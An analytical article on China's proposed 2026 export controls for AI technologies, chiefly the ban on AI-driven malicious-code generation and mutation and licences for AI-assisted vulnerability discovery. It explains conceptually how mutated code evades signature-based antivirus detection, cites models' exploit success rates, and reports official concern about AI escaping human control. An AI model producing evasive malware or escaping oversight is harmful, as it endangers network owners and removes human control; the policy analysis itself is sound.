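# China's national-security case for its 2026 AI export controls, and the proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology

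## The October 2026 announcement and the law behind it

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export ("the catalogue") lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain it. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed 40 additions: 23 technologies in artificial intelligence, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They invited public comment until 15 November, but from the day of the announcement they required exporters to register exports of the 40 technologies in advance.

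One of the proposed entries would ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. MOFCOM put this danger first when it explained the AI entries to the public. Most of the 23 AI entries cover other things, including large models, computing clusters and chip design. The main question about the draft is how far the danger of malicious code can justify those entries.

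### What the ministries published

The governing document is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. This short document contains a paragraph on the proposed additions, instructions for sending comments, the registration duty, and two annexes, one with the draft entries and one with the registration form. The AI entries cover large models, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), computing clusters and information processing. The solar entries cover the manufacture of polysilicon, wafers and cells, along with key equipment that embodies the technology. The biomedicine entries cover cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs and disease-causing microorganisms.

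MOFCOM published a Q&A with the draft, and the financial site JRJ reprinted the Q&A in full as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). In it, the ministry's spokesperson said China would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The 14 include malicious-code technology and the production of solar modules from perovskite and tandem cells. The 26, which would require export licences, include the use of AI to find software flaws that an attacker could exploit or a defender could repair, and the engineering of polysilicon lines with a capacity of 30,000 tonnes a year or more.

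According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposed ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Critical information infrastructure is a Chinese legal term for networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public life.

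The ministries' controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. Products made with the listed technologies would also generally not need a licence, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

It is less obvious when AI technology has left the country than when solar-factory technology has. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. A company can instead sell API access, which lets customers use the model over the internet while the provider keeps the weights. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, the spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Under that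 test, deploying a restricted model locally overseas would be an export, but selling API access to it would not.

### Bans and licences

The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, both adding and removing entries. In the last revision, in July 2025, they added ways of making battery cathode materials and removed traditional Chinese building techniques, according to JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency.

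Every entry has the same three parts, which MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2008), an older edition, explains in its front matter. The first is a code number ending in J for a prohibited technology (*jinzhi*) or X for a restricted one (*xianzhi*). The second is a name, which is only a general heading, and the third is a set of "control points", which define the content, features and scope of what the state controls. The name alone therefore tells a reader rather little about what an entry covers. The 2008 edition's guiding principles for choosing technologies give the same four grounds for a ban as for a restriction: national security and public interest, health and the environment, other laws, and treaties. They include no test for deciding whether to ban or restrict a dangerous technology.

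For an exporter the difference is large. No one may export a prohibited technology, and exporters have no licence to apply for. A restricted technology can go abroad after a review, in stages that MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009) lays down:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province, which has 30 working days to decide together with the provincial science department.
2. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Before that it may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer or make any binding promise.
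3. After signing a contract, the exporter submits it, and the commerce department has 15 working days to check that it is genuine and to decide on the licence.
4. The contract takes effect only on the day the department issues the licence, and a later change in the technology means starting again.

The two official reviews can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, not counting negotiation. In the technical review, officials first ask whether the export would endanger national security, but they also consider science and industrial policy, including whether the deal would help sell Chinese equipment. In the trade review, they ask whether the export fits China's trade policy and helps economic development. Officials could refuse a licence for an AI model on any of these grounds, even if the technology was put on the restricted list for safety reasons.

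Technology that is not in the catalogue can be exported freely, though the exporter must still register the contract. This registration is a formality, because MOFCOM has three working days to complete it and the contract is valid without it.

The draft would add a lighter procedure, an automatic licence, for some restricted exports. The spokesperson said exporters would get the licence almost as soon as they reported a deal. Open-source releases and joint research using foreign resources are among the cases that would qualify. The details of the procedure are not yet settled. Article 17 of the Foreign Trade Law provides for automatic licences, but only for goods, and only those that are otherwise free to trade.

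The nearest precedent for the AI entries came in August 2020, when the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. The US government was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. The new entry meant that a sale including the algorithm would need a Chinese licence.

### The legal basis

The ministries' authority comes from the Foreign Trade Law, which China's legislature revised in December 2025, with effect from 1 March 2026. Article 18 of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025) lists twelve grounds on which the state may prohibit or restrict trade in goods or technology. The first covers national security, public interest and public morality. Later grounds include protecting health, domestic shortages and building up particular domestic industries, and the twelfth covers any other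 case of need. Under Article 20, MOFCOM works with other departments to draw up and adjust the catalogue on those grounds. Article 21 requires licences for restricted technology.

The ministries therefore did not have to prove a security threat to make these additions lawful. Announcement No. 48 cites the law and the regulations under it as a whole, without naming a particular ground. The security reasons are in the spokesperson's statement, a public explanation with no legal force of its own.

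The 2025 revision widened the ministry's options. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, a commentary on the new text, compared it with the old Article 15, which let the state restrict or prohibit trade on listed grounds but do little else. Article 18 adds a power to take "other necessary measures", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter* (2025). The open-ended twelfth ground is also new.

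Detailed rules stand in the State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), the regulations on technology imports and exports, in their 2020 version. Article 2 defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside by way of trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Patent sales and licences count, and so do transfers of trade secrets and technical services. (For the grounds of control the 2020 text refers to Article 16 of the Foreign Trade Law, the number in force before later amendments moved the provision.)

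A separate regime under the Export Control Law covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In April, MOFCOM (2026) used it to bar exports of such items to seven EU entities, including the arms maker FN Herstal. Dual-use technology falls under this regime, not the catalogue's licences, as the ministries restated in MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), the notice of the July 2025 adjustment.

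### The interim registration

The 40 additions are a proposal. The duty to register is already law, and it runs from 16 October 2026 until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter must register on MOFCOM's online platform before any of the following:

- transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licensing a technology held in China for use abroad;
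- a change by which a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology held in China;
- any other case in which MOFCOM has expressly asked for registration, by notice or otherwise.

The third trigger covers company takeovers, since a foreign buyer can gain control of a technology without any file crossing the border. The duty also applies to exports that began before 16 October but were not yet complete. The spokesperson added that exporters must register every export of the listed key equipment for solar power.

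Exporters use the form to report basic information about themselves and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. They may combine several technologies in one entry if all go to the same recipient at the same time. Exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology fits the draft's descriptions, which may still change, but they may consult the ministries if they have difficulty.

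The announcement does not require approval. Once a company has registered, the draft does not stop it from exporting even technology that the ministries propose to ban outright, although an existing control might. The ministries could have gone further, because Article 20 allows them, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily ban or restrict a technology before it enters the catalogue. For the malicious-code entry, whose danger the ministry puts first in its case, registration is a mild interim step. It does let MOFCOM see who is selling what to whom, and the spokesperson said it was meant to help the ministry learn the demand for such exports and guard against potential risks.

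The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register. Article 73 of the Foreign Trade Law probably applies, though neither ministry has said so. The spokesperson based the interim duty on Articles 18 and 20 of that law, and Article 73 penalizes anyone who does not carry out "necessary measures" under Article 18. Where no other law sets the penalty, MOFCOM can confiscate the illegal gains and fine the exporter one to five times their amount if they reach 500,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan if they do not. It can also bar the exporter from the trade concerned for one to three years. By comparison, an exporter who neglects the ordinary registration of a free technology contract gets a warning, and a fine of at most 50,000 yuan for refusing to correct the failure.

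### Status in early December 2026

The comment period closed on 15 November. No final catalogue, revised text or summary of the comments was found as of early December. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, and China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses dated 2 November, both described the controls as proposed. PBS News also reported that, at the time of the proposal, China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents.

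MOFCOM opened the previous revision for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the final version followed on 15 July, a little over six months later. The same interval would put the final version of the present revision in late April 2027, but one earlier case is weak evidence for a forecast, and the 2025 changes were far fewer. Those changes took effect on the day the ministries published them, so exporters may have no grace period between the end of registration and the start of the bans.

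## The ministry's argument, step by step

The spokesperson's statement consists of eight answers. The fourth contains the security case for the AI entries, which takes up a heading and four sentences and is followed by a longer passage on openness. Most foreign readers read the security case in news-agency translations, which changed its meaning in several places. Its Chinese wording is identical in JRJ's reprint and the copy published by CCTV News, part of the state broadcaster.

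### Premises and conclusion

Set out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI creates risks, some inherent in the technology and some derived from it (内生和衍生风险), and countries around the world are paying close attention to them.
2. Attackers can use technologies such as AI-based generation and mutation of malicious code against sensitive systems. (Mutation changes the code so that it does the same harm but no longer looks the same to security software.) The spokesperson's examples were critical information infrastructure (关键信息基础设施), the defence industry (国防军工) and core government systems (核心政务). Attackers can also use such technologies to get round national security defences.
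3. If "non-state actors or malicious entities" (非国家行为体或恶意实体) obtain them, the result may be harm to national security and to the "common security of humanity" (人类共同安全).
4. The Chinese government therefore applies "necessary management" (必要管理) to technology of this kind. Its aims are to secure a safety baseline, prevent abuse, keep AI under human control at all times and advance the international governance of AI.

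The conclusion also depends on two claims the spokesperson did not make: that criminals or terrorists can get such technology through exports from China, and that they have no equally good source elsewhere. If they had one, a Chinese ban would only change their supplier.

The spokesperson claimed only that attackers "can" use the technology (可被用于) and that harm "may" follow (可能). When the harm could be very large, even a small chance of it can justify acting before any occurs. But a mere possibility of harm is a stronger argument for a licence requirement than for a ban, because a ban also stops buyers who want to test their own defences. "Necessary management" could mean either one. The spokesperson did not explain in the answer why the ministries chose a ban for malicious code and only a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, although an attacker could use a newly found flaw against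 the same systems.

The ban would also reach beyond the non-state actors and malicious entities named in the premise, since Chinese companies could not sell the technology even to a friendly foreign government. A good reason for such breadth is that software is easy to copy, so a sale to a trustworthy buyer may end with an untrustworthy one. The spokesperson came close to this argument in the first answer, on the background to the revision, by mentioning the danger of "improper spread" (不当扩散), but did not connect it with malicious code.

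The spokesperson was asked why the ministries wanted to add all 23 AI technologies, but the answer's conclusion covers only "technology of this kind" (这类技术), and the one technology it names is malicious code, followed by 等 ("and others"). The answer's second numbered consideration, to "encourage open source and openness" (鼓励开源开放), is a reason for not restricting exports. The only support for the other 22 entries is therefore the phrase "and others" and some general remarks in the first answer that would apply to almost any advanced technology. In that first answer, the spokesperson said that AI, biomedical and solar technologies were increasingly used in sensitive fields, that all major economies had some degree of export controls, and that China had to guard against technology getting out of control.

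### "AI-driven" or "autonomously driven"

The spokesperson called the malicious-code technology "AI-driven" (人工智能驱动的) in the second answer, which lists examples of the proposed bans, but "autonomously driven" by AI (人工智能自主驱动) in the fourth, which gives the reasons. The newsflash from the business outlet Yicai and the JRJ and CCTV News copies also have "autonomously" in the reasons, so the difference is not a slip by one website. Xie and Huang wrote "AI-driven" in both places in their report for Xinhua, perhaps to correct an error or only to make the wording consistent.

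The wording affects how much the ban would cover. "AI-driven" fits any tool in which a model writes or alters malicious code, even on a person's instructions. "Autonomously driven" suggests a system that decides for itself what to write or when to change it. Suppose a security company sells a program that produces attack code whenever an engineer asks for it, so that a client can test its own network. That program is AI-driven but not autonomous in any strong sense.

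The wording also affects the argument, because the spokesperson gave two aims that address different dangers: preventing abuse and keeping AI under human control. A criminal who orders a model to write a virus is abusing it, but a person is still in control. Control is in doubt only when the system chooses its own targets or keeps changing and spreading its code without instructions. If the ban covers everything AI-driven, the aim of human control supports only part of it, and the spokesperson used the most alarming case to defend a broad ban.

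Loss of control was already a theme of Chinese policy before the draft. Warnings by researchers at Anthropic, an American AI developer, that powerful models could escape human control had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Also in September, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a new version of its AI governance framework, which is non-binding guidance. The framework deals mainly with autonomous agents and AI in physical machines, and treats "loss of control" as a core risk, Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns, AFP reported in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus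 Beijing on national security risks* (2026). The ministry could easily have added "autonomously" to its October answer to match this language, though no official has explained the word.

What exporters may sell will depend on the control points in the final entry, not on either of these wordings. Until that entry is published, companies deciding whether to register will probably consult the statement, the ministry's only public explanation so far.

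### How the argument changed in English

The two wordings appeared in different news reports. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), described systems that generate and modify malicious software autonomously, following the ministry's fourth answer. AFP, in Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), called the technology "AI-driven", following the second answer. Each report is faithful to its source, but someone who read only one would not know that the ministry had used both wordings.

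"Misuse and abuse" is the Associated Press's translation of 滥用恶用 in the statement. It appears in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), published by Fortune. The term 滥用 means improper or excessive use, and 恶用 means use with bad intent. "Misuse and abuse" are near synonyms in English and lose that difference, so "abuse and malicious use" would be closer.

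The same translation changed the argument in a more important way. In Chinese, the government applies necessary management "to technology of this kind". In the AP version, it is implementing "such necessary measures", with no mention of the technology, so readers could easily take this as a defence of all 40 proposed controls. Fortune's page title goes further and links "misuse and abuse" to exports of AI, chips and solar power together. In the Chinese, the phrase occurs only in the answer on AI, and the spokesperson gave quite different reasons for solar power. The title also says China is "implementing" the restrictions, which the article correctly describes as planned. AP left out the last of the four aims, advancing the international governance of AI.

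Reuters shortened the list of targets to "critical infrastructure" and national security. In English, "critical infrastructure" suggests power stations and pipelines rather than networks and information systems. Neither the agency reports nor any version of the statement mentions "civilian infrastructure". Although much of the critical information infrastructure serves civilians, that paraphrase would be wrong, because the spokesperson also named the defence industry and core government systems and did not separate civilian from military targets.

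Some reports included vulnerability discovery in the threat. AFP wrote that the 26 technologies facing restrictions included some "with hacking capabilities", probably meaning AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) said the ministry's warning about attacks on infrastructure covered both malicious-code technology and vulnerability discovery, but the spokesperson named only malicious code in that warning. The phrase "and others" may well include vulnerability discovery, but EconoTimes presented this interpretation as the ministry's claim.

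### The reassurances

Much of the statement is about the limits of the controls. The spokesperson called the revision a routine part of managing technology trade and said it "does not target any specific country, region or entity" (as translated in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026).

The procedure is routine, but the scale of this draft is unusual. The ministries issued the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to MOFCOM's answers on the July 2025 revision. An official also described the 2023 revision as routine. In that revision the ministries deleted 34 entries, added 4 and amended 37, which cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, according to *因时而变* by Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) of the law firm Han Kun. In 2025 they deleted three entries and added one. Now they propose 40 additions, and the spokesperson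 mentioned no deletions. If each addition became a separate entry, the catalogue would grow by about 30 per cent.

The stated reasons have changed too. In 2025 MOFCOM said it wanted to protect "economic security and development interests" (经济安全和发展利益), and Duan and Lu's account of the 2023 revision contains the same wording. That wording does not appear in the 2026 statement, where the answer on AI cites national security and the security of humanity. The economic motive may remain, however, because the spokesperson promised to keep the catalogue up to date by removing technologies that are "not advanced or backward" (不先进或落后). If danger were the only test, the ministries would remove a technology once it had become harmless or freely available, and outdated technology is not always harmless, since old malicious code can still damage systems that nobody has updated. The promise makes more sense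 if the ministries also want to protect a technical lead.

The claim that the draft targets no country is correct as far as the rules go, since the bans and licences would apply to every destination. However, the rules would not treat all destinations equally, because the spokesperson promised extra help for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when they serve capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making. The United States is the obvious country to suspect as a target, given the rivalry over AI, and a rule can be useful against a rival without naming it, but the statement alone is not enough to establish what the ministries intended.

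The spokesperson said that the list was "precise and limited" (精准有限) and that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. The list is less precise than that description suggests, because the spokesperson also said that only "most" of the proposed entries (多数技术) have specific technical thresholds. A company whose technology falls under one of the other entries has no numerical threshold to check it against.

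The ministries also said that they and the departments overseeing the three industries had asked research institutes and industry associations for detailed assessments and had listened to leading companies. They have not said which companies, or what the assessments found. The claim has some outside support, since Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne. The draft is milder than such limits because it does not restrict API access. Perhaps the companies argued for this, but no published record shows it. According to Duan and Lu, the ministries narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology in the 2023 revision after hearing from industry, so public comments on this draft may also lead to changes.

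The last reassurance is about openness. Besides automatic licences for open-source releases and some other exports, the spokesperson offered support to developing countries and called for talks with other governments on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. These promises are compatible with the security argument, since a state can hold back a few dangerous tools and share the rest. But they also limit the argument, because publishing a technology makes it available to anyone who would misuse it. The ministry therefore needs a reason to believe that the technologies it would let companies publish are safe to publish, and its statement doesn't give one.

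### The reasons for biomedicine and solar power

The spokesperson defended the biomedical controls on biosecurity grounds, saying that technology for handling disease-causing microorganisms "and others" (again 等) bears directly on human health and national biosecurity, and that banning its export would protect both China and the rest of humanity. That is a strong reason for the entry on microorganisms but a much weaker one for cell and gene therapy platforms. A Chinese company could not sell such a platform abroad but could still license it to a foreign partner, and a licence would spread any dangerous knowledge just as a sale would. The rule looks designed to keep ownership of valuable intellectual property in Chinese hands. On solar power, the spokesperson said that growing use in aerospace, defence, unmanned equipment and high-security infrastructure was raising the security risks of exporting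 the technology. Solar cells do power satellites and some drones, and Global Times mentioned space applications for heterojunction cells, one of the types on the proposed restricted list. But the draft also covers the engineering of very large polysilicon lines, whose output goes mostly into ordinary panels. In the answer on solar, the spokesperson referred to protecting national security "and interests" (国家安全和利益), which leaves room for commercial aims. Xie and Huang left the security reasons for both fields out of their Xinhua report, so the only specific security threat it described was in the part on AI.

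### What the statement omits

The spokesperson cited no incident in which anyone had used AI-generated malicious code against China or any other country, and did not estimate how likely such an attack is or how far an export ban would reduce the chance of one. The statement names no specific adversary and refers only to non-state actors and malicious entities in general.

Chinese officials have been more specific elsewhere. In September, according to Martin, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen said some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of flaws and carry out complex hacking tasks, which put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Even Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. MOFCOM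 itself is often willing to name the United States. In July, it accused Washington of smearing Chinese AI companies after American officials threatened to investigate them for "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another).

Diplomacy may explain some of the restraint in October. The talks with the United States on AI safety were making progress, and naming an American threat would have undercut the claim that the draft targeted nobody. The argument also has a weakness, because Chen's examples were American models, and a Chinese export ban would not keep those from attackers. To justify the ban, the ministry would need cases in which the dangerous technology came from China.

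The spokesperson offered no such case and did not say whether any Chinese company now sells malicious-code technology abroad. The ministry may not know, since it is using the interim registration to learn about demand for such exports.

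## The malicious-code ban and the licence rule for finding vulnerabilities

The ministries propose to ban the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" (人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术) and to require a licence for "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology" (人工智能辅助漏洞挖掘技术). Both names come from the spokesperson's statement, and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) uses almost the same English for the ban.

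The exact limits of each entry depend on the control points in Annex 1. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that translates parts of the annex, gives codes and thresholds for models, agents and chips but does not quote the two cyber entries. The analysis here is therefore based on the entries' names and the spokesperson's explanations. The control points may settle some of the open questions.

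At least three other AI entries are directly connected to security. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the Chinese wording of two of them in its report *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed rule | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation | Ban | Name only |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Licence | Name only |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Ban | Code 266501J |
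| Agents "specially or mainly" for critical information infrastructure, defence, core government work and similar uses | Ban | Must reach a "high performance level" |
| Advanced agents in general | Licence | Code 266505X; splitting a task into at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents working at once, at least 200 tools |

"Core data", the top category in China's Data Security Law, covers data that bear on national security, the backbone of the economy or major public interests.

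The ban on agents for sensitive uses depends on what a system is for, while the licence rule for advanced agents depends on measurable performance. The malicious-code entry's name refers only to what the technology does. An agent built mainly to protect China's power grid could therefore be banned even though its purpose is wholly defensive, probably because an attacker could learn from it how the grid's defences work. An agent that finds flaws in ordinary commercial software would need a licence, perhaps under two entries if it is powerful enough.

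### Generation, mutation and signatures

Generation produces a new harmful program, while mutation disguises an existing one. The disguise can work because antivirus software has traditionally recognised malicious code by its signature, which analysts take from a sample they have already caught. A signature can be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, or a telltale stretch of code. Even a tiny change to the file changes the hash, and a larger change can remove the telltale stretch. Software that relies only on signatures will let the disguised program through until analysts catch it and send out a new signature, even though it does exactly the same damage as the original.

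安天's *2025网络安全威胁的回顾与展望* (2026), the annual review of a Chinese antivirus company known in English as Antiy, reports that the company had captured about 1.58 billion malicious programs by the end of 2025, including 124 million that year, or about 340,000 a day. It puts the number of corresponding hashes on the order of ten billion. The company limits how many samples it counts of a virus that changes form, because huge numbers of files containing the same virus but with different hashes would otherwise distort its statistics.

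Defenders can also watch what a program does, for instance whether it suddenly starts encrypting every file on a computer. This may still detect a mutated program that keeps its harmful effect. The spokesperson's warning about getting round national security defences therefore applies more strongly to systems that depend on signatures than to those that watch behaviour.

Shape-changing viruses are also much older than today's AI models. Judging by its name, the proposed ban would not cover a conventional program that alters malicious code by fixed rules, however much harm the altered code did, because the program doesn't use AI. The entry therefore covers one way of producing such code rather than the code itself. The ministries may have singled out AI because a model can rewrite code in ways that nobody programmed in advance.

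### Why a ban for one and a licence for the other

The ministries have not explained the difference, but the most plausible reason is that defenders need vulnerability discovery at least as much as attackers do. If a software maker learns of a flaw first, the maker can release a repair for every user, and the flaw loses its value to attackers as users install it. Malicious code has no comparable use outside testing and research. SecurityLab's *Великая китайская нейростена* (2026), a report in the Russian security trade press, likewise noted that the tools covered by the licence entry help specialists find errors but can also help to prepare attacks.

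Tools that find vulnerabilities can also help defenders. The Chinese security company 360 has built a system called Tulongfeng (图龙锋), which found six serious flaws in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to 环球网's *360图龙锋破解OpenAI自检盲区，最新发现Codex 6个高价值安全漏洞* (2026). At least one could have let an attacker remotely run any code on a victim's machine. OpenAI can repair such flaws once it knows of them. It also launched a similar tool, Codex Security, in March and released an open-source command-line version at the end of July, according to 新智元's *OpenAI满世界抓漏洞，结果被中国AI反杀！Codex再曝0day* (2026). A Chinese ban on flaw-finding tools would therefore have deprived foreign defenders of a supplier without keeping the technology from attackers.

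The licence rule may also have a commercial purpose. On 29 October, less than two weeks after the draft, 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reported the first results of a test for vulnerability-discovery agents. The test, run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has twelve requirements covering the variety of targets, the complexity of tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of findings. 360's Tulongfeng was the first system in the country to pass. The certification suggests that the institute expects such products to find buyers, and under a licence rule 360 could still seek them abroad, with officials reviewing each one.

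The distinction is less clear than it looks, though. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network often needs an unknown flaw more than a new virus, since the virus is useless until it gets in. Finding vulnerabilities also often involves writing code, because researchers usually prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a short program that uses it. If exploits count as malicious code, a discovery tool that proves its own findings would move from the licence rule to the ban, and better tools are more likely to be affected. A sensible control point would exempt proof code that does no damage, but neither item's name makes clear whether the ban covers such code.

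The word "assisted" in the licence entry is also unclear. Read literally, "AI-assisted" might exclude a system that works entirely on its own. The state institute's test counts automation as a merit, so the best tools will need little human help, and a literal reading would exempt the strongest of them. The ministries are very unlikely to want that, and exporters would be unwise to rely on it.

The spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology in general, according to Xie and Huang, and did not exclude vulnerability discovery. But a licence is useful because it allows a check on the buyer, and a published tool has no particular buyer. Unless the final rules make an exception, a company could publish a vulnerability-finding system for everyone more easily than it could sell a single copy to a foreign bank.

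### Three tools near the line

The first case is a company that tests its clients' networks by attacking them with permission. Much of the software for this work replays attacks that people wrote earlier, and the ban would not seem to apply to it because no AI generates the code. But if a model writes or alters the attack code for each client, the software does what the ban's name describes. The company could argue that code used with the network owner's consent isn't malicious. That is a weak argument under an export rule, because whoever receives the tool abroad can use it on any network. A purpose test like the one for sensitive agents would help an honest company, but a dishonest one could pass it just by calling its product a testing tool.

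The company might instead keep the software in China and run the tests over the internet. The spokesperson's exemption for API access and online services refers to restricted large models, so the company could not assume that it covers prohibited technology. But the generator would stay in China, and if the ministries apply their test for restricted models to the ban as well, a Chinese company could produce attack code to order for foreign customers without breaking the catalogue's rules. Much of the danger that the ministry gave as its reason for acting would then remain. Officials could close this gap by using the 2001 regulations on technology trade, which treat the transfer of technical services as a possible export.

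A malware generator used to train detectors is harder to judge by purpose. An antivirus company may produce thousands of variants of a virus in a closed laboratory so that its software learns to recognise new versions. The company's aim is defensive, but a criminal could use the same generator to produce variants, so an exemption for defensive purposes would let the technology that the ban targets leave the country. A ban makes sense here, and it need not harm the company much. The proposed controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies, so the company could keep the generator and sell the trained detector abroad. It could not share the generator with a foreign laboratory, because the easier treatment for joint research applies only to technology that is eligible for a licence.

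The viruses that the generator produces are also products of the technology, so the exemption for products would cover them. Read literally, the draft would ban the export of the generator but not of its viruses. The ministries surely do not intend this. They probably wrote the exemption with solar panels and medicines in mind. For software, the control points need to separate harmful products from harmless ones.

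The third tool, a general coding model, matters most, because it can do both kinds of work and far more people use it. According to RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026), GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, in August and put its weights online two weeks later. EconoTimes reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack on a flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai said these abilities grew faster than it expected late in training. Because GLM-5.3 is a general coding model, a rule based on purpose would miss it, though one based on ability might cover it.

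A ban based on ability would cover too much to fit the ministries' own plans, because most strong coding models can write some malicious code if their safeguards fail or someone removes them. It would make the separate licence rule for the largest models redundant and contradict the spokesperson's promise that most AI technology could still be exported freely. The ban must therefore cover something narrower, such as systems built or specially trained to produce malicious code, and the know-how for building them. SecurityLab seems to read it this way, since its summary refers to technologies for creating AI that can find flaws and write malicious code by itself.

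Developers already treat general models as covered by the draft. Token Runner reported that on 23 October the AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, most likely because of the entry on large models. Under the narrow reading of the ban, a model like MiniMax's would need a licence at most, while a version retrained on a collection of viruses would be a prohibited technology. Makers of models with some security training, which fall between these two cases, would need a precise control point to know where the ban begins.

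### What the ban would add to existing law

China already has several laws against hacking tools. The Cybersecurity Law bans supplying programs or tools made specially for breaking into networks, disrupting them or stealing their data. Article 285 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime, in serious cases, to supply tools made specially for breaking into computers or unlawfully controlling them, or to supply any tool to someone the supplier knows is doing either. Article 286 makes it a crime to deliberately make and spread destructive programs if the consequences are serious. A person in China who sells a virus generator to a foreign criminal may therefore already be committing an offence.

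But these laws depend on a tool's special purpose, the seller's knowledge or the harm done. Prosecutors would struggle to apply them to a general testing tool sold in good faith to a buyer who later misused it. The Cybersecurity Law also applies mainly to networks inside China, so its reach is uncertain when both the buyer and the target are abroad. Under the proposed ban, officials would only need to show that someone had exported the listed technology. They could act before any attack and without proving the buyer's intentions. The ban would also cover patent sales and a foreign takeover of the company, which the hacking laws do not address.

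The closest existing rules on vulnerabilities are the provisions on security flaws in network products, which three Chinese government departments issued in 2021. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People who find flaws may not pass undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals, except to the product's maker. 360 could therefore tell OpenAI about the flaws in Codex, but could not tell a foreign security company or government until the details were public.

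The 2021 provisions control knowledge of particular flaws, and the proposed licence would add control over the means of finding them. A foreign buyer that had a Chinese discovery system could search for flaws on its own without having to report them to any Chinese ministry. The licence might therefore keep tools from criminals and also help the Chinese government keep learning of new flaws early. No official has given this second reason, but it fits the earlier rules well.

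The ban's effect also depends on what China's other export lists already cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in the introduction to its translation of the catalogue's July 2025 edition that China also has two lists of dual-use items. Attack software has obvious military uses, and under the ministries' own rule, dual-use technology belongs under the export-control regime. The ministries have not said why this technology belongs in the catalogue instead. If an older catalogue entry or a dual-use list already covers some of these tools, the ban would replace an existing licence requirement with a prohibition for those tools.

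The catalogue has included bans on security technology before. In their 2020 amendments, the ministries redefined bans on technology for encrypting satellite data and the signals of BeiDou, China's navigation system. Those bans keep foreigners from learning how China protects its own systems. The malicious-code ban is closer to an arms-control measure because it would keep a means of attack from spreading.

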